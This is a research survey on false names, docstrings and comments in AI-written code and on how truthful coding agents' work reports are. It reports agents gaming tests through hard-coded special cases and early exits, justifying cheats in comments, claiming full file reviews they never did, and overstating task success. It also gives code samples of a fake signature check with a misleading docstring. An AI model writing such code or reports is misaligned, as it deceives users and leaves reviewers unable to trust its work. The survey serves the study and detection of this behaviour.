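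Wang and colleagues call a function name inconsistent if it doesn't fully convey what the function does, and many of the names that fit this definition aren't false. In 34% of their cases, the developer had made the name more specific, such as by changing `getAddress` to `getDestinationAddress`. The old name was true but incomplete, because a destination address is an address. The 58% of cases in which the developer replaced words with unrelated ones are the most relevant to honesty, though even there the old name may have been merely unclear.

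Newer language models may understand the code better, and Wang and colleagues expected them to improve detection. But the models may also prefer more detailed names even when the existing ones are adequate. *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names* (2025) tested four models on 496 names from scientific code. When the models changed a name, they tended to make it longer, and LLaMA's replacements had 66% more words on average than the originals. A model's preference for `verify_message_signature_with_public_key` over `verify_signature` doesn't show that the shorter name is false.

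### Conventional names on the wrong code

These tools mostly find names that are unusual for the code, so they are poor at catching a coding agent that misdescribes its work. An agent that names functions out of habit will usually choose the conventional name, whether or not the function does what the name implies.

A tool that has learned from similar code may then suggest the same name. Something like this happened with the function that returned only an estimate. Reviewers had rejected its name, `size`, as inexact, but Cognac also generated `size`, so its comparison found a perfect match.

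Extra context can make a false name harder to detect. Li and colleagues use the names in and around a function instead of the structure of its code because earlier work had found that names were better predictors of a function's name. That is sensible if the surrounding names are accurate. But if an agent wrote the whole file, it also chose the names of the inputs, the class and the neighbouring functions, and GTNM would read the agent's docstring as well. For `verify_signature`, all of that text would suggest that the function checks signatures, and only `return True` would show that it doesn't. An agent that made matching false statements would therefore look more consistent than one that described the function correctly in the docstring but carelessly left the old name in place.

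A detector meant to measure honesty should therefore see as little of the agent's own wording as possible. Liu and colleagues remove some of it by replacing the names of local variables with their types. Asking a model about the code in a fresh session, without comments and with neutral names, removes more. Nobody would guess that a function verifies a signature after seeing only `return True` and three inputs called `a`, `b` and `c`. In longer functions, though, neutral names would also hide information that a reader needs, such as which number is a price and which is a quantity.

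Comparing agents by how many of their names these tools flag would be nearly useless. Suppose 4% of one agent's names are inconsistent and 2% of another's. At the error rates Wang and colleagues measured, the tool by Liu and colleagues would flag about 58.8% of the first agent's names and 58.5% of the second's. A small difference in style could easily change these rates by more than 0.3 percentage points.

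Simple rules about words such as "is" and "get" are a better starting point, because they flag few names and the reason for each flag is easy to see. They still partly measure convention. For example, a Python version of `containsField` that returned the object it found, or `None` if it found nothing, would break the rule for "contains". But it would normally work as a yes-or-no answer in an `if` statement, because Python treats most objects as true and `None` as false. For names that describe an action, such as "verify", "delete" or "save", an investigator would do better to write down what a caller would expect and test whether the function does it.

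Without such a test, the tools could score the less honest of two agents higher. For example, two agents might both write `return True` because the cryptography library won't install, but one calls the function `verify_signature` and the other calls it `accept_any_signature`. The second name is true but rare, and Høst and Østvold suggest that a name that fits no common pattern could count as a naming bug.

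## Are readers misled by false names and comments?

A false name or comment does harm only if a reader believes it. The reader may be a programmer, an agent that calls the function from another file, or a language model checking whether the names and comments match the code. The checking model has a particular weakness because it also uses those names and comments to understand the code.

### Guessing instead of tracing

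When a user asks about code, a model may guess what a function does from its name without reading the body. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), a report on the model's testing, describes a test for this habit, which the company calls lazy investigation. Anthropic wrote small, deliberately misleading codebases. In one, a function silently capped a value it received, and the model had to follow the value through several files to work out what it would be when another function passed it along.

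The trap might look like this:

```python
# settings.py
def set_timeout(seconds):
    client.timeout = min(seconds, 30)

# startup.py
def configure(seconds):
    set_timeout(seconds)
```

Anyone who reads only the second file will expect `configure(120)` to set a timeout of 120 seconds. It sets 30, because `min` returns the smaller number.

Opus 4.8 made no errors on the test, and the next-best model, Opus 4.7, was wrong 25% of the time. In June, Anthropic reported a similar test of Claude Mythos 5, which got one question wrong. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on lazy investigation, but it tests whether the model would take a healthy server out of service on confusing evidence. Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on that test because it was more hesitant to act, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models read code. Anthropic's September *System Card*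 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on lazy investigation.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less predictive of long sessions, where Claude is most likely to cut corners. Anthropic also doesn't say how many questions there were. With 20 questions, a model that normally gets 14% wrong would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The prompt also included an instruction to trace the code, which a user who just wants a new feature wouldn't give.

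Anthropic also doesn't say whether any names or comments in the codebases were false. The name `set_timeout` is closer to a half-truth, since the function does set a timeout but the name leaves out the cap. The test therefore measures whether a model checks its guesses, which isn't quite the same as whether it believes false statements.

Another test in the same series comes closer to that. A user passes on a teammate's subtly wrong example of a command for a tool the model has never seen. The model can look up the correct form before running anything. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did so almost perfectly, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command first and correct itself afterwards. Trying first works tolerably well with commands because a wrong one often produces an error message, but a false docstring usually doesn't. An agent that calls `verify_signature` and gets back True, as expected,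 has no reason to check what the function does.

### Reading code without its names

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests how much models depend on names by renaming everything in two collections of Python code without changing what the code does. One collection contains classes with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long, and the other contains programming contest solutions with names typically two characters long. GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick then described the code.

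Descriptions of whole classes got much worse. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and even the least affected model, DeepSeek V3, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. With the original names, GPT-4o recognized one program as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described line by line how the program updated a grid and never mentioned a game. On the contest solutions, three models lost only 3 to 6 points, and Llama 4 gained slightly. The names in those solutions had revealed little, and a standard algorithm is recognizable from its structure.

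These scores measure how closely a description matches a reference, so a model that gets every step right still loses points if it doesn't recognize the code's purpose. But a line-by-line account may be what someone looking for mismatches needs.

Le and colleagues also had the models predict what the code would return for a given input. Names shouldn't matter at all here, since the computer ignores them. The researchers kept only complicated code, 37 classes and 96 contest solutions, and tried four kinds of renaming. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over the four models:

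| Names in the code | Classes | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Numbered placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Words from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Strings that look alike | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| False names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Renaming usually lowered accuracy, but false names lowered it no more than meaningless ones on the classes, and less on the contest solutions. If the models had believed the names, false names should have lowered accuracy the most. The worst results came from strings that look alike, perhaps because the models confused one variable with another. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-Coder, which did worst on the classes when the names were false, falling from 92.6% to 83.7%. But with only 37 classes, differences of a few points between kinds of renaming are weak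 evidence.

The task probably made the models harder to mislead. To predict a function's result for a particular input, a model has to work through its lines, so a false name is only a distraction. Describing a function demands less, so a model could more easily rely on a false name instead of reading the code. The study doesn't show whether this happened, because its scores for descriptions combine the different kinds of renaming. However, Le and colleagues cite CodeCrash, a benchmark that adds misleading comments to code, as evidence that models rely too heavily on natural-language cues. The four models are now old, and newer ones may read more carefully.

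Names can also mislead a model by reminding it of code it has seen before. Le and colleagues made new inputs for the same programs so that the right answers differed from those in the published collections. Llama 4 still gave the old answer on nine contest problems with the original names, five with look-alike names, and three with false names. The original names apparently helped the model recognize a familiar program and recall its usual result. This is a worry for detectors, because most functions called `verify_signature` in a model's training data presumably do verify signatures.

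### When a false comment helps

A reader who already knows that the code is faulty can benefit from a comment that doesn't match it. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues (2026) collected 116,372 faulty Java functions together with the developers' corrections. GPT-3.5 used the corrected version of each function to write five one-sentence comments, covering what the function does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what properties it has. The researchers then placed these comments above the faulty version. Many of the comments must have been false of the faulty code, because they described behaviour that only the corrected version had.

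The comments helped both models fix bugs. A small model the researchers trained on commented code reproduced the developer's exact correction for 9.8% of the test functions when it saw the comments and 2.8% when it didn't. GPT-4.1, without extra training, went from 6.1% without comments to 8.6% with them. A repair can be right without matching the developer's word for word, so the true success rates are probably higher. Code alone often isn't enough to identify a bug. Vitale and colleagues give the example of `return sorted(list)`, which is correct if capital letters should affect the order and wrong if they shouldn't.

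The researchers then tried comments that GPT-3.5 had written from the faulty code. The models repaired code about as well as they had without comments, or slightly worse. Exact repairs fell from 3.26% to 2.92% for one version of the small model and from 2.78% to 2.67% for another. Vitale and colleagues call these comments incorrect because they document the wrong logic, but an honesty measure would have to count them as truthful wherever they described the code as it was.

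So the same false comment can help one reader and harm another. Someone repairing `verify_signature` can learn from its docstring what is missing, but someone calling it from another file is misled and has no bug report to make them suspicious. The experiment also makes the comments look more helpful than they would be in practice, because they were written from the corrected code, which nobody has before the repair.

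Even a true phrase can mislead a model. One comment said that a function catches exceptions "to set in the event", and the model's repair wrongly stored an answer in the event. When the researchers deleted that part of the comment, the model got the repair right. They also estimated how much each word influenced the successful repairs. In the smaller of their two trained models, comments as a whole had nearly as much influence as code. Comments on what the function does had the least influence, and the researchers suspect this is because the function's name already gave that information.

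### People as readers

The evidence about people is more indirect. Hofmeister and colleagues' timing experiment shows that developers use names, but it compared whole words with abbreviations, so it can't show what developers do when names are false.

An experiment could give three groups of programmers the same faulty function, with accurate, neutral or false names, and ask what it returns for certain inputs. If the group with false names made more mistakes than the group with neutral names, the false names would have misled them. If those two groups did equally badly, the false names would merely have failed to help.

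There are reasons to expect that people are misled. Checking takes time, and the false documentation that DocPrism found had survived in popular, widely read projects. But some readers may have noticed the errors without fixing them, and others may have known the project well enough not to be fooled.

### Hiding the text from the checker

Suppose an agent writes this version of the signature check:

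```python
def verify_signature(message, signature, public_key):
    """Check the signature cryptographically against the public key."""
    is_valid = len(signature) == 64  # standard signature format
    return is_valid
```

The function accepts any 64 bytes. But the name, the docstring, the comment and the variable `is_valid` all support one another, and a model that reads them first may treat the length test as one part of a real check. Somebody could also write such text deliberately to get bad code past an automated reviewer. Without the agent's wording, there is much less to be misled by:

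```python
def function1(input1, input2, input3):
    var1 = len(input2) == 64
    return var1
```

A detector could use this in five steps:

1. Remove the comments and docstrings, and replace every name the agent chose with a placeholder, including those in the functions that this one calls. Keep the names that belong to Python or to outside libraries, because the agent didn't choose them and they help determine what the code does.
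2. Run the project's tests to make sure that the renaming hasn't changed the code's behaviour.
3. In a fresh session, ask a model to describe what the function returns, when it raises errors and what data it changes. Give it the bodies of the called functions too, in case one of them caps a value or skips a check.
4. Give a second model this description, the agent's original claims, and a key that links each placeholder to its old name. Ask which claims the description contradicts. The second model doesn't see the code, so it can't reinterpret the code to fit the claims.
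5. Where a claim and the description disagree, run the original function on an input that would show which is right.

Here the first model should report that the function returns True when the second input has a length of 64 and ignores the other two. The key identifies the third input as the public key. A function that ignores the public key can't check anything against it, so the docstring is false. Running the function on a forged signature of the right length will confirm this.

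The placeholders should be easy to tell apart, because the models in Le and colleagues' study did poorly with look-alike strings. Numbered placeholders still lowered those models' accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the classes and 7 on the contest solutions. If only 2% of an agent's functions have a mismatch, extra misreadings on that scale could outnumber the real cases, which is why the last step matters. Le and colleagues tested output prediction, not mismatch detection, so their results can't show whether hiding the text would improve a detector overall.

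One could also ask the first model to describe the function again with the original names and comments restored. The code behaves identically in both versions, so if the descriptions contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If running the code shows that the first description was right, the agent's names and comments misled the model. Counting such cases would roughly measure how misleading an agent's names and comments are in practice, as well as how often they are false.

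The wording of the fourth step matters because a model may notice a fault and excuse it. Anthropic gave models a program that counted people of unknown age as zero years old. Mythos 5 warned that the zeros skewed the results but kept them and called them a "convention", while Opus 4.8 fixed the error. A detector should therefore check whether a claim is false, not whether the code is reasonable. The blind description is also likely to omit the code's purpose, and the detector shouldn't count that as a contradiction. For example, a description of updates to a grid that doesn't mention Minesweeper is consistent with a docstring that calls the program a game.

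## How often do AI agents write false names and comments?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure. A good study would take code known to be written by agents, check its names and comments against what the code does, and do the same for similar code written by people. Existing studies do only part of this. The closest is by Kang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that about a fifth of GPT-4's comments were inaccurate, but GPT-4 was describing functions that people had written. An agent describing its own code knows more about it, and may also have more reason to misdescribe it.

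### Finding out who wrote the code

Source files rarely record whether a person or an AI wrote them, so Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, tried to infer it from the text. They took a snapshot of eight open-source projects every October from 2021 to 2025 and ran nine programs on the snapshots to estimate whether a language model wrote the text. Most of these programs treat very predictable text as a sign of AI authorship, because language models tend to produce likely words.

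The method failed on old code. In October 2021, when AI coding tools had just appeared, the detector for code attributed 82% of the code in the Go-github project and 57% of the code in Guava to AI. Nearly all of these attributions must be false. By 2025 the shares had fallen to 70% and 38%, although developers were using AI far more. Ji and colleagues warn against treating the early figures as evidence of AI use. The detectors for comments weren't much better. The one with the highest F1 on comments of known origin still attributed 71 of 225 human comments to AI.

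The researchers sorted the suspected AI comments by type and checked their spelling, grammar, punctuation and vocabulary. In two projects, more than 70% of the sampled comments gave authorship, licensing or similar details. Such notices are probably predictable because programmers copy them from one file to the next. The researchers didn't compare comments with the code they described, or examine names, so even perfect detectors wouldn't have shown how often either was false.

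Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, relied on what developers said about their own code. They searched GitHub for saved changes, called commits, with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search returned 914 commits from 2022 to 2025, and after reading them the researchers kept 230. They also confirmed mistakes in 453 exchanges from ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI. From all this they drew up a list of 87 types of problem. Three of them concern names, comments or documentation that may be false:

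| Type of problem | Commits | Chat exchanges | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, misleading or unclear documentation | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Unnecessary or outdated comments | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Unclear or inconsistent identifiers | 5 | 2 | 2 |

That makes 30 cases out of roughly 800, or under 4%. Some of the 30 aren't mismatches, since unclear names and unnecessary comments can still be accurate. Documentation can also mean separate files rather than docstrings.

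More importantly, this is a share of complaints, not a share of the names and comments that AI wrote. A wrong function call crashes the program, so somebody fixes it, but a developer may never notice a false docstring, or may correct it without mentioning AI. The interviews suggest that this happens, because they produced 10 of the 16 complaints about incorrect or unclear documentation despite yielding only 185 relevant passages, compared with 683 commits and chat exchanges. The chats are also biased, because Tufano and colleagues kept only conversations in which ChatGPT had apologized for something, so false comments that went unnoticed were left out.

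### False when written, or false later

A project's version history can show whether a false statement was ever true, even if nobody knows who wrote it. In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used version history in a census of 59 Python projects on GitHub that described themselves as "cognitive architectures", which here means systems that connect language models to modules named after mental functions, such as a "theory-of-mind engine". The researchers pre-registered the census, fixing the sample and measurements before they downloaded anything. They then collected every Python file path mentioned in each project's top-level documentation and checked whether the file existed.

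In 25 of the projects (42%), the documentation gave at least one path to a file that didn't exist. Among these projects, the median share of paths that led to missing files was 8%, and the highest was about 80%.

A missing file could simply mean that the documentation is out of date. Git can settle this. Suppose the documentation mentions `workspace/broadcast.py`, and there is no such file. This command lists every commit that touched it:

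```
git log --all --full-history -- workspace/broadcast.py
```

If the list contains a deletion, the file once existed and the documentation is outdated. If the list is empty, the file was never in the recorded history, and the reference was false from the start. Of the 186 missing paths in the census, 159 (85.5%) had never existed, and 27 had existed but were later deleted. One project accounted for 66 of the 159, so the overall percentage depends heavily on it. But the pattern also holds across projects. In 18 of the 25, none of the missing files had ever existed, while in only two, all of them had.

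A docstring takes one more step, because the question is what the code did at the time. For `verify_signature`, an investigator could look for the commit that introduced the sentence:

```
git log --reverse -S"Check the signature cryptographically" -- auth.py
```

The next step is to restore the project as it stood at that commit and try a forged signature. If the old version rejects the forgery, the docstring was true and a later change made it false. Otherwise, the docstring was false from the start, and possible explanations include an honest misunderstanding, an abandoned plan or concealment. Chen and colleagues favour an abandoned plan as the explanation for their missing files, which they call "aspirational architecture", meaning modules that developers hoped to build and described in the present tense.

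An incomplete commit history can mislead. At least one project had only a single visible commit, and a file that developers deleted before publishing the project would look as if it had never existed. In a sample of 206 references that the researchers examined more closely, seven weren't claims about the project's own files. These included placeholders, such as `your_code.py`, and files from outside libraries.

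The census is weak evidence about coding agents. The projects use language models, but the researchers didn't establish whether an AI had written any of the code or documentation. They left out docstrings and checked only file paths, so any file that existed passed, whatever it contained. Chen and colleagues cite a separate audit of one such system in which 18 of 25 named modules produced values that never reached the system's output. The census would have passed all 18 names, though they probably misled readers more than a missing file would.

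The researchers found no relation between a project's share of missing paths and either its use of cognitive-science vocabulary (a rank correlation of −0.10, where 0 means no relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one) or its popularity (0.015). They had expected projects with more of this vocabulary to have a larger share of missing paths. With 59 projects, they could have missed a modest correlation. They also counted 13 projects as having no missing paths because their documentation contained no paths at all. Without those 13, the share of projects with a missing path rises from 42% to 54%. A measure for agents would have the same problem, because an agent that writes no comments would be counted as writing no false ones.

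### Placeholders, invented data and special cases

`verify_signature` is a placeholder presented as working code. A placeholder does little harm if it is labelled as one. *TODO* (2026) examines 81 code comments that mention an AI tool and describe something as wrong or unfinished, such as "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". Of these, 17 concern missing or incomplete features, and another 17 concern missing or incomplete testing. The study looked only for comments of this kind, so it can't show how many placeholders have no such comment.

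Invented data can make a name false. In one commit that Tufano and colleagues examined, Copilot updated a project to a new version of OpenSSL, a cryptography library. The project's constant `OPENSSL_SHA256` stored a checksum, a string computed from the library's file and used to check that a download is intact. Copilot replaced the old checksum with one it had made up, so the constant's name no longer described its value. Someone would have noticed this mistake quickly, because the program would have rejected the genuine download, but invented sales figures in a variable called `monthly_sales` would cause no error.

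Tufano and colleagues found 15 cases of invalid fixed values or placeholders but classified them as data-handling faults, not naming problems. Counting complaints about names therefore misses some false names.

An agent can also write code that handles only the tests it has seen:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, country):
    """Calculate the shipping cost from the weight and destination."""
    if weight == 2.5 and country == "FR":
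        return 14.90
    if weight == 10 and country == "US":
        return 48.00
    return 0
```

The function passes two tests and calculates nothing. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in the scoring code, although they answered, when asked, that users wouldn't want this.

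*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how often coding agents write special cases for the tests. It gave three agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote special cases in 2.1% of its solutions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did so in 0.7%, and Google's Gemini CLI in none. The other nine problems had tests that rejected correct answers or broke the problem's rules. Codex wrote special cases on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems is a very small sample, and all three models date from 2025.

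Claude also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of the sound problems. Such a program might compute the answer properly for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. The researchers don't count this as reward hacking, but a docstring describing the function as correct for any input would be false.

Rates of reward hacking don't measure how often agents write false names or comments, because either can occur without the other. An agent might special-case the tests and say so in a comment, which would be a hack with a true comment. Under the labelling rules in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), a placeholder that returns an empty string is an ordinary unfinished solution, not a hack. If its docstring said "Summarize the text", the docstring would be false, but it would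 not be included in a count of hacks.

### Comments that accompany reward hacks

An agent that takes a shortcut can admit it in a comment, not mention it, or describe the code as something better. Studies of reward hacking seldom record which of these the agent did, because their judges assess what the code does. One solution in *EvilGenie* has comments that both disguise a shortcut and nearly admit it. The tests required a particular number of decimal places for each answer, with no pattern. Claude promised a "flexible approach" in a comment, then wrote a list of checks for specific answers, such as one that printed "33.4" if the result was very close to 33.4. A second comment, just above most of these checks, mentions "known values with specific formats", which comes close to admitting that the program recognizes the tests. Gabor and colleagues didn't class the solution as a hack, because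 the program calculated the number and copied only its format.

Agents may note problems in comments that they don't report to the user. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) found that agents working with faulty tests raised concerns about them in their reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of 1,800 runs, but in the submitted answer in only 11.8%.

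The most detailed evidence comes from Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models until the models learned to cheat a test program. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail. The researchers then gave solutions that had passed, many of them cheats, to another model as examples of a team's earlier work. They gave that model's own passing solutions to a fresh copy of it, and so on through six copies. None of the copies had been trained to cheat.

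At each step, Claude Opus 4.8 read only the comments and docstrings attached to the cheating solutions. It judged whether they gave a reason or excuse for ending the program early, and rated how persuasive it was from 0 (no justification) to 5 (might convince a careful engineer). In nine chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro working on hard problems, justifications became more common and more persuasive from one copy to the next. Later copies also tended to put the early exit inside otherwise normal code, where a reader is less likely to spot it.

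These justifications may have helped the trick to spread. Suppose a small share *x* of the solutions in circulation are cheats, and each agent sees *k* of them. The chance of seeing one cheat is then about *kx*. If an agent that sees one copies it with probability θ, and an agent that sees none passes the tests with probability *u*, the share of cheats among the next agent's passing solutions is about

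next share = (*k*θ / *u*) × *x*

Cheating spreads if the factor in brackets is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated the factor at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheat came with a comment that justified it. Without such a comment, the factor was below 1. The comments may not explain the whole difference, because solutions with a justification may also have had better-hidden code. Repeating the test on the same solutions with the comments deleted would show how much of the difference was due to the comments.

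The ratings measure persuasiveness, not truth. A comment could openly state that the program exits early, give a poor excuse, and still be consistent with what the code does. Another could falsely call the exit a safeguard that lets the tests run properly. The published results don't separate these two kinds of comment. Hu and colleagues did sort the small models' written reasoning by whether it acknowledged the trick, hid it or presented it as legitimate, but reasoning isn't part of the finished code, and a model may be more or less open in its reasoning than in its comments.

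Even a false excuse may not be a simple lie. The researchers asked one of the small models whether ending the program early was a reward hack. The model recognized the trick in somebody else's code, but when asked about code it might write itself, it sometimes answered that the early exit prevented reward hacking. Training made this answer more common. If a model's neutral answers change like this, it is hard to say which one is the belief that its comment contradicts.

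### Comparing agents with people

The best estimate for human-written code comes from Xu and colleagues, who developed DocPrism and confirmed false documentation for 11% of the functions they examined in popular projects. The comparable figure for agents would be the share of their documented functions whose documentation is false, not counting documentation that only omits something. None of the studies of AI-written code reports this figure.

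Two large studies of agents' pull requests measure related things, but not how often names or comments are false. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 63.2% of 29,669 pull requests changed code without changing any documentation, from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin. However, many code changes leave existing documentation accurate. For example, when an agent fixes a function so that it does what its docstring promises, the docstring doesn't need to change. Consistent with this, agents updated documentation 1.6 to 2.1 times as often when they added a feature as when they fixed a bug. The study has no human figure for comparison. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 1.7% of pull request descriptions matched the code poorly.

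| Source | Rate | What the rate counts | Author of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 11% | Functions with confirmed false documentation | Probably mostly people |
| Kang and colleagues | About 20% | Comments with at least one inaccurate statement | GPT-4, about human code |
| Chen and colleagues | 42% | Projects with at least one path to a missing file | Unknown |
| *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* | 63.2% | Pull requests that change code but no documentation | Agents |
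| Gabor and colleagues | 2.1% | Solutions to problems with sound tests that special-case those tests | Claude Code |

The same errors can produce very different rates depending on the unit counted. An agent might open 10 pull requests with 10 functions each, and make five claims in every docstring. If each pull request contains one false claim, 2% of the claims are false, 10% of the functions have a false docstring, and 100% of the pull requests contain a false claim. The agent would look better or worse than the developers in DocPrism's sample depending only on which rate was published.

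Only the census has a comparison group counted by the same rule. It consists of five classic cognitive architectures, including ACT-R and Soar, from a research tradition older than language models. Chen and colleagues found no missing paths in any of the five, but with so few projects the difference from the other 59 could be chance (p = 0.059). Some of the five may also have scored zero because their documentation mentions no files. The comparison is between older and newer kinds of software, not between human and AI authors.

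## How truthful are agents' reports about their work?

Researchers have measured agents' reports about their work far more thoroughly than the names and comments agents write in code. The reports are the natural comparison because the same agent writes both about the same work. Published rates of false or misleading reports range from under 2% to over 80%. Agents differ, but much of that range comes from differences in what each study counts and what it checks the reports against.

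### Claims to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming with a set of five tasks called OverclaimBench. In each task, an agent reviews a collection of files, writes a one-page brief and reports how it scoped its review. One collection has 100 files from a billing service, and another has 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection fits within the models' context windows, so the agents could read every file.

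The researchers check each review in three steps:

1. A program finds every line that occurs in only one file of the collection.
2. It searches the results of the agent's tool calls for those lines. If at least one line from a file appears there, the agent has touched that file.
3. If the agent left any file untouched, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) reads the agent's report and the list of untouched files. It decides whether the report falsely claims a full review, admits the gap or doesn't mention it.

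If an agent reports that it read all 100 files but its record contains lines from only 62, the record contradicts the claim whatever the agent intended. The researchers can therefore identify false claims without inferring intent, but their results can't show how many of those claims were lies.

Across 1,140 runs of 12 models, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% misled the user. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

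The models misled users in different ways. When Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a full review. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. Grok-4.6 has the best record of the 12 models if only false statements count, but Opus 5 has the best if silence counts too. Anyone designing a measure based on docstrings would also have to decide whether to count omissions.

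The test counts a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and the test could not count any of these runs as overclaiming.

To test whether agents that falsely claimed a full review had missed anything important, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. These agents missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that warned the user their review was incomplete missed 76.8%.

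Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, and in half of these runs they told the agent to hand parts of the work to subagents, which are extra copies of the agent. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

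Delegation makes it harder to judge the honesty of the agent that writes the report. A subagent might say that it read every file when it hadn't, and the main agent might repeat this in good faith. The main agent's report would be false but consistent with what it had been told. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

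These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. The researchers chose large collections with nested folders partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks harder for that model.

In a side experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In some reports, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and said that every step had a justification. The researchers suggest, but haven't established, that the model recognized a familiar argument and described it instead of the one in the file. An agent could write the docstring of `verify_signature` in the same way.

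### Reports from real sessions

Agents also make unsupported claims in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from sessions that developers of public projects had chosen to share. They compared each report's claims with the conversation and tool results that came before it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more.

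A claim is unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record shows, so an unfaithful claim can still be true. In one session, an agent checked its code for errors but kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). It reported "All clean", although that line can appear even when there are errors. A later check found a formatting error, but the claim would have been unfaithful even if the code had no errors. A docstring counts as false only if the code contradicts it, which is a stricter standard.

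Yang and colleagues don't present 37% as the rate for agents in general. Their sample contains no private company projects, and developers may not have shared sessions whose results they discarded.

To find out what agents misreport, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
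|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 unfinished tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent program without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said its fix was in a pull request that had closed an hour before the fix existed |

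The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They may overrepresent errors that users easily notice.

Many of these claims could have appeared in docstrings, where the two examples below would have been mismatches. One agent reported that `resumeSession` filters out certain sessions before it displays the results. The agent had written code to do this, and the tests passed, but in some cases an earlier `return` left the filter without the list it needed. In another session, an agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create database tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist", but the routine discarded every instruction it received.

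Correcting an unfaithful claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took far longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and nearly 13 minutes.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector on the language model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of the work before it, picks out the claims that can be checked against the record, and looks for the four kinds of error in the table. It quotes the evidence for each verdict. As a baseline, they gave the same model access to the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

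On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting unfaithful claims and one for recognizing faithful ones:

macro-F1 = (88.91% + 97.21%) / 2 = 93.06%

The lower score matters more here because the aim is to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of them, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The baseline caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These figures imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful, so the result doesn't depend on an artificial even split between faithful and unfaithful claims. The scores may still be somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues left out claims they couldn't settle, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

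One error that FaithDetector caught shows how similar this task is to checking comments. A report described a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The baseline missed this. FaithDetector was also sometimes too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although that command normally creates it.

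### Claims to have finished

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found fewer false reports, but they counted only final reports that contradicted what the coding agent had done, the files it delivered or the feedback it had received along the way. They had asked the coding agents to build new AI agents from written requirements or to improve existing ones.

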